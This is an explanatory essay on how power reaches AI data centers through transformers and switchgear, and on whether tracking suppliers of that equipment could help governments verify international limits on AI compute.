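# The many suppliers of medium-voltage equipment in data centers, and what they mean for monitoring

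## How electricity gets from the grid to the servers

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The largest ones now train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, AI data centers in the United States will together need 20 to 30 gigawatts of power by late 2027, compared with about one gigawatt for the city of Seattle.

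Electricity reaches a large data center at a voltage far too high for computers and is lowered in stages. The middle stage, medium voltage, carries power around the campus at roughly 1,000 to 35,000 volts. The main equipment at this stage is switchgear, which divides and protects the supply, and distribution transformers, which lower the voltage for use inside a building. A large site has dozens of these transformers, and many manufacturers sell them. Judging whether an outsider could find or count AI clusters by tracking such sales first requires knowing what the equipment does and how much of it a given number of servers needs.

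### From the transmission line to the rack

A cable loses power as heat in proportion to the square of the current, so halving the current cuts the loss to a quarter. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. Engineers therefore keep the voltage high for as long as they safely can, and lower it only near people and machines. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces the whole route.

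Electricity arrives on a transmission line, typically at 138, 230 or 345 kilovolts (kV), which ends in a high-voltage substation, a fenced yard of circuit breakers, switches and meters. One or more large power transformers in the substation reduce the voltage to medium voltage. In a transformer, alternating current in one copper coil magnetizes a steel core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in a second coil. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of their voltages. On a campus that draws 150 megawatts (MW), the transformers might take in about 350 amperes at 230 kV and deliver about 2,500 amperes at 33 kV.

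Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the usual rating of these transformers at 50 to 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equivalent to megawatts). The industry often reserves the term "large power transformer" for ratings of 100 MVA and up, so many data center transformers are at the bottom of that class or just below it. Manufacturers generally build them to order because each transmission line has its own characteristics, and buyers wait more than a year. The average wait for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026).

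Some data centers have no such transformer of their own because the utility delivers power at medium voltage from a large transformer in its substation. In the reference design (a published model plan) that Siemens (2026) announced for Nvidia-based sites with 100 MW of servers, power arrives at 34.5 kV.

The power next reaches the medium-voltage switchgear, a row of metal cabinets that engineers call a line-up. The cabinets hold circuit breakers, switches, relays and meters. They split the incoming power among cables to the separate buildings and halls, and they cut off a cable when a fault sends too much current through it. Voltages vary from site to site, and *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) lists 12.47, 13.2, 13.8, 22 and 34.5 kV as common. Factories assemble the cabinets from standard product ranges, but the site's drawings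 determine the number and order of the breakers. ABB argues in *Next-Generation Medium-Voltage Architecture for AI Data Centers* that campuses of 200 to 500 MW should rely more heavily on medium voltage to save copper and low-voltage equipment.

Each cable ends at a distribution transformer, usually rated 2.5 or 3 MVA, which lowers the supply to a few hundred volts (415 or 480 in American designs). A padmount transformer is a distribution transformer in a locked outdoor cabinet on a concrete pad; smaller versions stand outside shopping centers and apartment blocks. A unit substation combines the transformer and its medium-voltage and low-voltage switchgear in one assembly. Distribution transformers are close to catalog products, unlike the custom-ordered transformer at the grid connection. Data center designers even choose the size of their building blocks to suit them. Many industries use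 3 MVA transformers and 3 MW generators, which makes both cheap and easy to buy.

Behind each distribution transformer, a low-voltage switchboard divides the power between servers and cooling. A diesel generator of 2 or 3 MW usually stands beside it, and an automatic transfer switch moves the load to the generator if the utility supply fails. The generator takes about a minute to reach full output. Until then, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), made up of power electronics and batteries, powers the servers. In Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 100*, a plan for a small AI data center, each of the 2.5 MVA transformers that supply the servers feeds a 3,000-ampere switchboard and two UPS units of 1,250 kilowatts (kW), which are also standard products.

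Either power distribution units (PDUs) or enclosed metal bars called busways then carry the electricity to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. A rack in an ordinary data center draws about 10 kW. The computing racks in Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI* draw 130 kW each. Inside the rack, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and small regulators next to the chips lower it to the voltage the chips use. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a possible successor to this conventional route, the solid-state transformer, which would replace the distribution transformer with power electronics.

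### Megawatts, megavolt-amperes and spare equipment

Servers are rated in megawatts and transformers in megavolt-amperes. A megavolt-ampere measures apparent power, which is voltage times current (with a constant factor for three-phase supply). A megawatt measures real power, the part that delivers energy. In an alternating-current system, the current can fall out of step with the voltage, and some of it moves back and forth without delivering energy. This current still heats the copper, so the transformer has to be big enough to carry it. The ratio of real to apparent power is the power factor. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say the gap between real and apparent power is typically 5 percent, for a power factor of 0.95, and that operators often allow for 10 percent to be safe.

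There is a much bigger gap between the equipment a site needs and the equipment it buys. Engineers write N for the number of units that the load requires. If a load requires ten transformers, an N+1 design has eleven and a 2N design has twenty. Other designs spread the spare capacity across units that all run all the time. *Flex*, by Zhang, Kumbhare and colleagues, describes such a design in Microsoft data centers, written as 4N/3, in which four UPS units share a load that three could carry. Each unit runs at no more than 75 percent of its capacity, and when one fails, the other three pick up its share and rise to up to 100 percent. Vertiv uses the same scheme under the name "4 to make 3", and Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Data center design considerations* includes a three-to-make-two version. In general, if a site installs *x* units for every *y* it needs, each may carry up to *y*/*x*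 of its rating, and the site buys *x*/*y* times the equipment that the load requires.

That multiplier depends on the operator's practices. Zhang and colleagues built a system that lets Microsoft use the reserve capacity to run up to 33 percent more servers, and that slows or shuts down the less critical ones when a unit fails. AI sites can go further and drop much of the reserve. In *Infinite scale* (2025), Microsoft's cloud chief Scott Guthrie describes a site near Atlanta where the local grid is dependable enough that the AI chips run without on-site generators, UPS systems or duplicate power feeds. Two sites with the same computing capacity can therefore have quite different amounts of electrical equipment, and examining a single transformer does not show which kind of site it went to.

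### A worked example: 100 MW of servers

A site with 100 MW of servers could support about 80,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on an estimate by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues that 20,840 H100s need about 25.9 MW, including their servers. That is a substantial but no longer exceptional cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster that trained xAI's Grok 4 model had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the capacity of different chips as a number of H100s.

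The calculation assumes that cooling and other overhead add 20 percent to the servers' power draw, that the power factor is 0.95, that each distribution transformer carries 2.5 MVA at full load, and that the site has either no spare transformers or one spare for every three it needs.

- Total load: 100 MW × 1.2 = 120 MW
- Apparent power: 120 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 126 MVA
- Distribution transformers without spares: 126 ÷ 2.5, rounded up, is 51
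- Distribution transformers at four for every three: 51 × 4/3 = 68

At the grid connection the same 126 MVA needs only two transformers of, say, 80 MVA, or three with a spare.

The count is lopsided because, for the same power, current rises as voltage falls. A load of 126 MVA draws about 320 amperes in each conductor at 230 kV and about 176,000 at 415 volts. The main switchboards in the Schneider and Vertiv designs handle 3,000 and 6,000 amperes, so designers have to split the load into dozens of parts before stepping it down to low voltage. A 2.5 MVA transformer at 480 volts delivers almost exactly 3,000 amperes, the rating of the switchboard that Schneider pairs with it.

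Challa and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, provide a good outside check because their design is not tied to any manufacturer. They build a data center from identical blocks, each with its own distribution transformer, generator and switchboard. For 100 MW of servers in blocks of 2.5 MW, the design uses 40 distribution transformers of 4 MVA and four large transformers of 50 MVA, including one spare. Their sizing rules give quite different counts for other block sizes. The table compares those counts with the worked example and some others, all scaled to 100 MW.

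| Design | Distribution transformers | Rating of each |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, no spares | 51 | 2.5 MVA |
| Worked example, four for every three | 68 | 2.5 MVA |
| The same, with Siemens's ratio of total load to servers | 77 | 2.5 MVA |
| Challa and colleagues, 1.5 MW blocks | 67 | 2.5 MVA |
| Challa and colleagues, 2.5 MW blocks | 40 | 4 MVA |
| Challa and colleagues, 5 MW blocks | 20 | 7.5 MVA |
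| Microsoft building, scaled up | 42 | 3 MVA |
| Schneider Electric, scaled up | 131 | 2.5 and 1.5 MVA |

The Microsoft row comes from a real building. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues used an aerial image to count four transformers outside each of five halls, for what they believe is 48 MW of servers. The Schneider row is an extreme, and nobody would build a 100 MW site that way. It scales up a design for 3.8 MW of servers, and small sites need more spare transformers relative to their load. That design has three transformers for the servers, where two would be enough, and two for the chillers, where one would be enough.

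The overhead is the weakest of the four assumptions. A factor of 1.2 is realistic as an annual average, since Schneider gives 1.16 to 1.23, depending on the climate and the cooling scheme. But a transformer must handle the load in the hour of the year when the chillers run hardest. Siemens sizes its facility at 136 MW for 100 MW of servers, and the peak load in the Schneider design is more than 1.6 times the server load. So the counts of 51 and 68 are probably low for transformers of that size, although larger transformers could bring the count well below them.

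A data center with 100 MW of servers probably has 40 to 80 distribution transformers and two to four large ones. Distribution transformers also greatly outnumber large ones at bigger sites. For a 500 MW site, Challa and colleagues give 200 distribution transformers, 20 upstream transformers of 50 MVA each, and four of 250 MVA each at the grid connection.

### Wood Mackenzie's forecast

*The US data centre electrical equipment market*, published by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in late April 2026, estimates this demand nationally. The American Public Power Association and tED Magazine's *US Data Center Electrical Equipment Market Surges* both give the report's unit figures for hyperscale sites, the very large data centers of the biggest technology companies. The last two columns below show each figure divided by the number of switchgear units in the same year.

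| Equipment | 2025 | 2030 | Per switchgear unit, 2025 | Per switchgear unit, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padmount transformers | 1,573 | 9,395 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 786 | 4,698 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Automatic transfer switches | 786 | 4,698 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Power distribution units | 1,966 | 11,745 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Panel boards (low-voltage breaker panels) | 5,111 | over 30,500 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

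Every category grows almost exactly sixfold over the five years, so the proportions stay the same. Real purchases would be very unlikely to follow that pattern while rack power is climbing and some operators are giving up their backup systems. The analysts very probably forecast capacity in megawatts and multiplied it by a fixed list of parts. That is a sensible way to make a forecast, but it means the unit figures add no information to the capacity forecast and are not evidence that anyone counted shipments, in 2025 or any other year.

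The figures are presumably yearly purchases, since 1,573 transformers of 2.5 MVA would serve less than 4 gigawatts, and the same release puts US data center capacity at about 24 gigawatts in 2026. "Units" of switchgear are also hard to compare. Wood Mackenzie has one for every two padmount transformers, while Challa and colleagues have four sets for 40 transformers, most likely because one long line-up can do the job of several short ones. Spending estimates differ too. The release has annual spending on data center equipment rising from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030, whereas Bloomberg Government's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion (Correct)* (2026) gives the starting point as $2.6 billion in 2025.

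### What supplier-based monitoring is for

Wood Mackenzie's method estimates the parts needed from megawatts, and supplier-based monitoring would do the reverse. Such monitoring means learning about data centers from the orders, deliveries, records or staff of the companies that equip them. The monitor could be a government, a treaty body or a research group.

The number of backup generators at a data center gives a rough estimate of its server capacity, but the accuracy depends on the guess about how much capacity each generator backs up. According to Epoch AI, plans for one of the data centers in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 emergency diesel generators. If each generator backs up a block with 2.5 MW of servers, as in the Argonne design, the site would hold about 600 MW of servers. With blocks of 1.5 MW, it would hold about 360 MW.

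People want estimates of data centers' power capacity because an AI developer's abilities depend heavily on its computing capacity, and power is the best outward sign of that. A government that wanted to limit the largest training runs, or to check that a rival was keeping to an agreed limit, would need a list of large clusters that did not rely on their owners' reports. Satellite images already provide part of that list. Epoch AI points out that the cooling equipment at a large AI site is easy to see from above, though outsiders often cannot tell who is using the computers. Supplier records might fill in some of the missing information, and might do so earlier. Wood Mackenzie estimates that critical electrical components take 18 to 36 months from order to delivery, so some orders may exist before there is much to photograph.

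At the example 100 MW site, a monitor could look for the two to four large transformers at the grid connection, the several dozen distribution transformers and their switchgear, or the roughly 80,000 chips.

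## The case for watching only the grid connection

The narrowest monitoring plan is to watch only the two to four large transformers at the grid connection. No one seems to have argued for exactly this plan in print. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories. Five of the eight proposals include monitoring of power consumption, but no category covers sales reports from transformer makers. Anyone making the case has to assemble it from research on AI chips, proposals for finding hidden data centers, and the trade press on the transformer shortage.

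### Why a concentrated supply helps

The case for watching only the grid connection starts from a principle first worked out for chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can oversee computing hardware more easily than data or algorithms, because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to hand over chips, and anyone with access can count them. Oversight is easier when few companies supply the hardware. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces, and Nvidia has had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data center chips.

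A concentrated supply helps a monitor in two ways. The monitor needs only a few firms' cooperation to see nearly all sales, and buyers who want to avoid those firms have no other supplier. The second advantage lasts only while no new suppliers enter the market. Sastry and colleagues therefore stress that chip supply is inelastic as well as concentrated. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear within the life of an agreement.

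The same test applies at each voltage level in a data center. Low-voltage equipment fails it, since a single large site may buy hundreds of standard breaker panels. Medium-voltage equipment does little better, since the five leading makers of distribution transformers hold only about 20 to 30 percent of the world market, according to MarketsandMarkets' *Top Companies in Distribution Transformer Industry*. The large power transformer looks more promising.

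### Large transformers are hard to buy quietly

Utilities told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that a large power transformer can cost as much as $10 million, and hundreds of thousands of dollars more to move. These custom-built units also take years to arrive. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives average lead times for the second quarter of 2025:

| Equipment | Average lead time, weeks |
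|---|---|
| Generator step-up units (which raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage) | 143 |
| Power transformers | 128 |
| Three-phase padmount transformers | 46 |
| Switchgear | 44 |

More recent figures mostly describe the long end of the range. S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), an interview with the head of the largest transformer maker, Hitachi Energy, gives waits of up to 40 months. pv magazine cites analysts at the consultancy PwC, who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (November 2026) said an order could take more than three years. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits of over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 for the largest. None of these figures is an average comparable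 to Wood Mackenzie's 128 weeks, so it is unclear whether the typical wait has changed since mid-2025. For the largest units, though, two years or more still seems normal.

With waits this long, a monitor gets early notice, and a developer who learns that a supplier reports its sales cannot easily start over with another supplier.

New factories also take a long time to build, and their owners announce them well in advance. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* lists a $457 million Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia, due to become the largest US plant for large power transformers by 2028. It also lists a Siemens Energy plant in North Carolina, the company's first in the United States for such transformers, which should begin production in early 2027. Federal and state agencies offer tax breaks and loan guarantees for such projects, so companies are unlikely to build them in secret. A monitor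 could probably keep a complete list of the plants that can make the largest transformers, at least in countries with an open business press.

Customs records are a second way to track transformers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that governments use customs data to follow key components of large AI facilities. A Wood Mackenzie analyst quoted by pv magazine estimated that imports would supply 80 percent of US power transformers in 2025, compared with 50 percent of distribution transformers. At that share, US customs data would capture most power transformers even if foreign makers reported nothing.

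The transformer is also part of a larger connection that is hard to conceal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city and needs specialized electricity infrastructure, such as large transmission lines. Publicly available satellite images already show the lines that serve aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which have comparable needs. A developer could bury the line, but the digging would take a long time and be visible to satellites. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a secret data center. They also expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

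They rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and give it no credit at 1,000. Their argument is the strongest part of the case because it is based on power lines and consumption, and would hold even if no transformer maker ever reported a sale. A developer might find a manufacturer willing to keep a sale secret, but the finished substation would still be visible at the end of a transmission line.

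### The coverage argument

Reports on medium-voltage equipment would mostly reveal sites whose owners do not mind being found. This is the argument for ignoring that equipment and watching only the grid connection, even though more data is normally better.

Partial reporting by suppliers is useful for counting developers who are indifferent to monitoring. Suppose reporting suppliers make a share *c* of all distribution transformers sold. An indifferent developer chooses a maker on price and delivery, so the monitor sees the order with probability *c*. If the developer splits the order between two makers chosen independently, the probability that at least one reports rises to 1 − (1 − *c*)², which is 84 percent when *c* is 60 percent. The monitor can also divide the reported total by *c* to estimate the whole market.

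A developer who wants to hide a site will find out which makers report and order from one that does not. The monitor will then miss the site whenever one non-reporting maker has enough spare capacity to supply it, even if *c* is 90 percent.

The 100 MW example site's 68 distribution transformers would be 4.3 percent of Wood Mackenzie's figure for US hyperscale demand in 2025 and 0.7 percent of its forecast for 2030. A fairly small manufacturer could fill the order.

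How high would *c* have to be to prevent this? Let *M* be the number of transformers sold in a year and *f* the fraction of their output that non-reporting makers can free up for a new customer. Together they can offer *f*(1 − *c*)*M* transformers. If the buyer can divide the order among them, an order of *q* transformers stays hidden as long as *q* is no larger than that, so the monitor needs

*c* > 1 − *q*/(*fM*).

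Hyperscale demand is also too small a value for *M*, because the same factories supply hospitals, warehouses and shopping centers. Wood Mackenzie estimates a 2025 shortage of 27,546 three-phase padmounts, with demand 13 percent above supply, which implies a supply of roughly 210,000 units a year. Many of those units are too small for a data center, so the right value is between the hyperscale figures and 210,000.

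| Market | Units a year | Share taken by 68 units | *c* needed if *f* is 10% | *c* needed if *f* is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hyperscale, 2025 | 1,573 | 4.3% | 57% | 86% |
| US hyperscale, 2030 | 9,395 | 0.7% | 93% | 98% |
| All US three-phase padmounts, 2025 | about 210,000 | 0.03% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Even the lowest of these thresholds is about twice the combined market share of the five leading makers. The highest would require reports from nearly every maker, however small. A shortage doesn't necessarily keep *f* low either, because a buyer in a hurry can outbid others, and AI developers can pay a great deal. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) quotes Yury Dvorkin, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University who studies the shortage: "Transformers will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium."

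So the monitor would spend its effort recruiting many manufacturers and would mostly find sites it could already see at the grid connection. The developers it most wanted to find would have bought elsewhere. The argument seems right if the goal is to catch evasion, but it is weaker if the monitor only wants a good national estimate.

### The same arithmetic at high voltage

An order for the grid connection's large transformers is a tiny share of its market, as is an order for medium-voltage equipment, so either could go unnoticed in sales records. Rystad Energy expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new transformer manufacturing capacity to come online in 2026. The example site needs three 80 MVA transformers, including a spare, or about 0.1 percent of that addition alone. If large transformers are easier to monitor, it must be because *f* is close to zero or because *c* can come close to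 one.

The shortage is the main reason to think that *f* is low. POWER Magazine reports Wood Mackenzie's estimate that US supply of power transformers would fall 30 percent short of demand in 2025. Even a maker with free floor space may lack parts. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, mentions two-year lead times for bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current into and out of the transformer's tank.

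Patrick Tarver, a broker, disputes that capacity is so tight. He told POWER Magazine that there is no shortage and that he could deliver a standard substation transformer, in any voltage class, within 12 to 14 months of the approval of the initial drawings. He thinks utilities wait longer because their vendor lists and qualification rules exclude unfamiliar suppliers. Tarver has an interest in saying this, since he typically adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory price, and the magazine calls the picture difficult to validate. But his figure is close to Rystad's 12 months for most units, and a developer trying to avoid notice would be likely to buy from suppliers outside the usual lists. If Tarver is even half right, some manufacturers have the capacity to build three more transformers.

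The shortage may also ease at high voltage while worsening at medium voltage. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the annual US shortfall in power transformers will shrink from 7,373 units in 2025 to 1,106 in 2030, as factories expand and renewable energy projects slow down. Over the same period, it expects the shortfall in three-phase padmounts to grow from 27,546 to 43,731. The Johns Hopkins researchers are more pessimistic about transformers in general. They forecast a gap of almost 15 percent over the next four years if demand stays high, though Tuddenham notes that supply would keep up in their scenario of modest growth. If a monitoring scheme relied on order books being full, as they are in 2026, they might be much less full by the end of the decade.

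Some firms also refurbish older equipment while they wait for new units, according to pv magazine. A refurbished transformer would not appear in any manufacturer's current sales. Other firms buy production slots before they have settled on a site, so an early order is less informative than the long lead time suggests.

### Is the market concentrated enough?

The published market shares are discouraging. MarketsandMarkets' *Top Power Transformer Companies* attributes about 30 to 40 percent of the power transformer market to the top global players and the rest to regional and specialized manufacturers. That market is only slightly more concentrated than the one for distribution transformers, and far less concentrated than the one for advanced chips, which TSMC dominates.

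However, "power transformer" is a broad category in these statistics. If each of the 7,373 units missing from the US market in 2025 cost $10 million, the shortfall alone would be worth $74 billion, while MarketsandMarkets values the entire world market that year at about $30 billion. Most power transformers must therefore be far smaller and cheaper than the ones at a large data center's substation. Fewer plants can build units of 100 MVA and up, so the market for them could be considerably more concentrated than the whole category, but the market shares do not show whether it is. The 128-week average also covers the whole category, so it probably understates the wait for the largest units.

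A reporting scheme would depend heavily on the participation of Chinese manufacturers. Powell, in *How Transformer Shortages and System Dynamics Threaten America’s AI Ambitions*, puts their share of the global transformer market at around 50 percent and says that their exports rose by nearly 36 percent in 2025. The average export price he gives, about 205,000 yuan ($29,000), shows that most of the exported units are small, so China's share of the market for large transformers may be quite different. Still, if Chinese manufacturers didn't take part, developers in any country willing to import from them would have an obvious alternative to the suppliers that report. The scheme would also reveal little about data centers in China, and a treaty between the United States and China would exist partly to check those.

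Although a monitor does not need a market as concentrated as the one for chips, it does need few enough makers that all of them might report. A few dozen plants could be manageable, but several hundred would not be. It is hard to be more confident without a count of the plants that can build the largest units. The case for watching transmission lines and substations directly is much stronger than the case for relying on manufacturers' sales records.

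Both versions of the plan also assume that the sites of interest have a large transformer to watch. Scher and colleagues consider power monitoring very useful at the level of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but servers with that capacity draw only about 12 MW, well below the rating of a single 50 MVA transformer. As chips become more efficient, more clusters will move toward such low power draws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and the improvement in chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. After three years at that rate, the same computing capacity would need about 32 MW.

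## The case for monitoring equipment suppliers inside the data center

A 32 MW cluster may have no large transformer of its own, but under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, it still needs about 17 distribution transformers, plus switchgear, cooling equipment and usually generators and UPS systems. The companies that sell this equipment will have records of each sale, and some of their staff will remember it. A few researchers have suggested that a monitor could use these records and memories to find secret sites.

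### What researchers have proposed

The works that make this suggestion discuss it only briefly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a system in which states declare the location of every advanced AI chip and inspectors check that none have been moved elsewhere. To find undeclared data centers, Baker would use satellites, inspect suspect sites, and monitor purchases of the equipment needed to build and run one. Baker gives purchase monitoring one line in a list and does not say which equipment to monitor or who should report the purchases. Baker also presents the whole system as a demonstration that arms control methods could work for AI, not as a policy recommendation.

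Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) go a little further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They point out that data centers have many specialized components besides chips, and that suppliers' public statements and privately disclosed documents could help reveal hidden sites. But they list this as one of 15 supplementary mechanisms, all of which they consider very limited in scope or clearly possible to circumvent.

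They have more confidence in the suppliers' employees than in the suppliers' documents. Their list of people who would know about an undeclared cluster includes staff at the companies that supply its chips, energy and other equipment, as well as construction crews and procurement officers. Whistleblower programs are one of the six main layers of verification they propose. They consider these programs simple and nearly ready to use, but aren't sure how well they would work. Their preference for employees makes some sense, because a company under pressure from its government can withhold or forge its records but can't be sure that everyone who worked on an order will stay quiet.

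Financial rewards may encourage supplier staff to report what they know. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a US program that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties resulting from their information. Three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Supplier staff may also matter more as AI takes over research work. Baker and colleagues expect that automation could shrink the number of people who develop AI systems, while people may still have to build and maintain the data centers.

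An informal proposal that circulates online is modeled on the systems banks and governments use against money laundering. The monitor would look for connections across public information about company registrations, customs data, building permits, job advertisements, grid connection requests and water use. The only information about electrical equipment would come from permits for upgrades to a building's electrical and cooling systems, and suppliers would not have to report anything. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a version in which banks would have to flag large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware. It cites as a precedent a US bank's report of suspicious activity in the early 2010s, which led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds. This one success gives little indication of how many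 reports investigators had to read to get it. A switchgear maker may also see only a single order from a customer, whereas a bank sees years of payments.

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from the makers and distributors of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes focusing human intelligence gathering on AI developers, data centers and chip producers. None of these proposals specifies which electrical equipment a monitor should track, so the case for tracking switchgear and distribution transformers has to start from general principles.

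### One site, many purchases

The coverage argument for watching only the grid connection considers one kind of equipment at a time. A data center needs many kinds, and a single report about any of them could expose it. Suppose a monitor has five channels: distribution transformers, switchgear, generators, UPS systems and cooling equipment. If each channel independently produces a report about a given site with probability *p*, the probability of at least one report from *n* channels is

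1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 30 percent, all five channels miss the site with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The monitor therefore detects it about 83 percent of the time, even though each channel alone misses most sites.

| Chance of a report from each channel | One channel | Three channels | Five channels | Ten channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
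| 60% | 60% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

This is the usual reasoning for combining imperfect methods. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, presents it as a general rule that every verification tool has weaknesses and that states should combine tools that offset one another's weaknesses. On this view, it doesn't matter much that many companies make distribution transformers, because the monitor can accept poor coverage of transformers if it also covers four other things, even poorly.

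Supplier reports could also help locate AI chips, because a three-ton transformer or a chiller has to go to a particular place. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but that its catalog of data centers accounts for only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible facilities, so a fuller search would find more, but it is still much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is.

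The reports are more useful if developers or governments must also declare their sites. Baker argues that compulsory declarations help even when a state lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. If a state claims to have declared every data center and the equipment in each, a supplier's record of a delivery to some other building contradicts the declaration. This works even if the monitor has records from only some suppliers, as long as the state is unsure which ones.

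A single report is weak evidence because hospitals, factories and warehouses buy the same equipment. If 10,000 innocent sites make similar purchases in a year and each channel wrongly flags 2 percent of them, each channel produces 200 false alarms. The monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting until two or three channels agree, but it will then miss more hidden data centers.

| Reports required before the monitor investigates | Hidden data centers detected | Innocent sites flagged, out of 10,000 |
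|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83% | 961 |
| At least two | 47% | 38 |
| At least three | 16% | about 1 |

A government might manage 961 investigations a year if it could settle most of them with a satellite image, but a small research group could not. Either could manage 38, but the monitor would then miss more than half of the hidden sites. The usefulness of the 83 percent figure therefore depends on how quickly the monitor can check leads, and the figure assumes that the five channels are independent.

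### One buyer chooses all the suppliers

Treating the choices of supplier as independent is a fair approximation if the developer doesn't care about monitoring. But a developer who is hiding a site picks every supplier to avoid detection, and if they can find out which transformer makers report, they can probably find out which generator makers do too.

Suppose such a developer reduces the chance of a report to 5 percent in each channel. The chance of detecting the site is then 23 percent with five channels and 40 percent with ten. If the developer avoids every supplier that reports, the chance is zero no matter how many channels there are.

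The channels can fail together in other ways too. One large manufacturer may sell transformers, switchgear and UPS systems, so if it decides not to report, three channels are lost at once. Some AI sites, like Microsoft's near Atlanta, have no generators or UPS systems, which leaves only three of the five channels. If each of those three detects 30 percent of sites, together they would detect 66 percent.

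A buyer can also make the suppliers' reports useless by ordering through a shell company. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists shell companies as a way around financial monitoring, and a shell company that orders all the equipment would put the same false customer in every supplier's records. The US Commerce Department has faced this problem in its controls on exports to Russia and Iran. According to the Wisconsin Project, a research group that follows weapons proliferation, the department now requires a license for any controlled item going to 18 addresses in Hong Kong and one in Turkey. The addresses belong to firms that set up and house companies for others. The requirement applies to every company at the address, so a procurement network gains nothing by registering a new company there, but it works only for addresses that the authorities already suspect.

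Defenders of supplier monitoring can reply that evasion causes delays. A data center can't open until the last essential piece of equipment arrives, so one slow supplier can delay the whole site. If avoiding reporting companies has an independent one-in-four chance of adding six months in each of five channels, the site has a 76 percent chance of being delayed at least that long. Having more channels therefore helps the monitor even against a careful buyer. Six months could be decisive in a race among developers, but a secret developer might be quite willing to wait if a treaty has stopped everyone else. A longer project also gives more people the chance to reveal it, though.

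After the site opens, the developer must still avoid reporting suppliers when breakers fail and a service technician orders parts. If, for illustration, there is a 2 percent chance each month that someone uses a reporting supplier by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in three years is about 52 percent. Errors by subcontractors may well be the monitor's best chance of catching the developer.

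Attempts to evade monitoring can themselves leave traces. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer who builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience building underwater, so the developer may have to hire one of them and risk exposure by its staff or by spies. Baker and colleagues note that the developer could choose a less exotic option, such as an underground site or a building that looks like another kind of facility, but they expect these options to cost more and involve more accomplices than an openly built data center.

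*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification? (2026)* concludes that an ordinary-looking industrial building presents an even lower barrier than an underground site, because the equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and staff can come and go without attracting attention. Such a building may be easier to detect once it is running, but detecting it would depend on satellites and power monitoring. The disguised building seems the more relevant case for switchgear and distribution transformers, because a developer who orders 17 standard transformers for a supposed factory doesn't need an unusual supplier and gives the usual ones no reason for suspicion.

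Extra channels help a good deal with careless or indifferent developers, somewhat with those in a hurry, and much less with a patient developer who has a plausible cover story. Two existing schemes show how this has worked for other goods with many sellers and mostly innocent buyers.

### Frequency converters and nuclear procurement

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed, and the speed of its motor depends on the frequency of the current. The grid supplies current at 50 or 60 hertz, and a frequency converter raises that to the hundreds of hertz or more that a centrifuge needs. Factories use similar devices to control pumps, fans and machine tools, so frequency converters are a natural comparison for switchgear.

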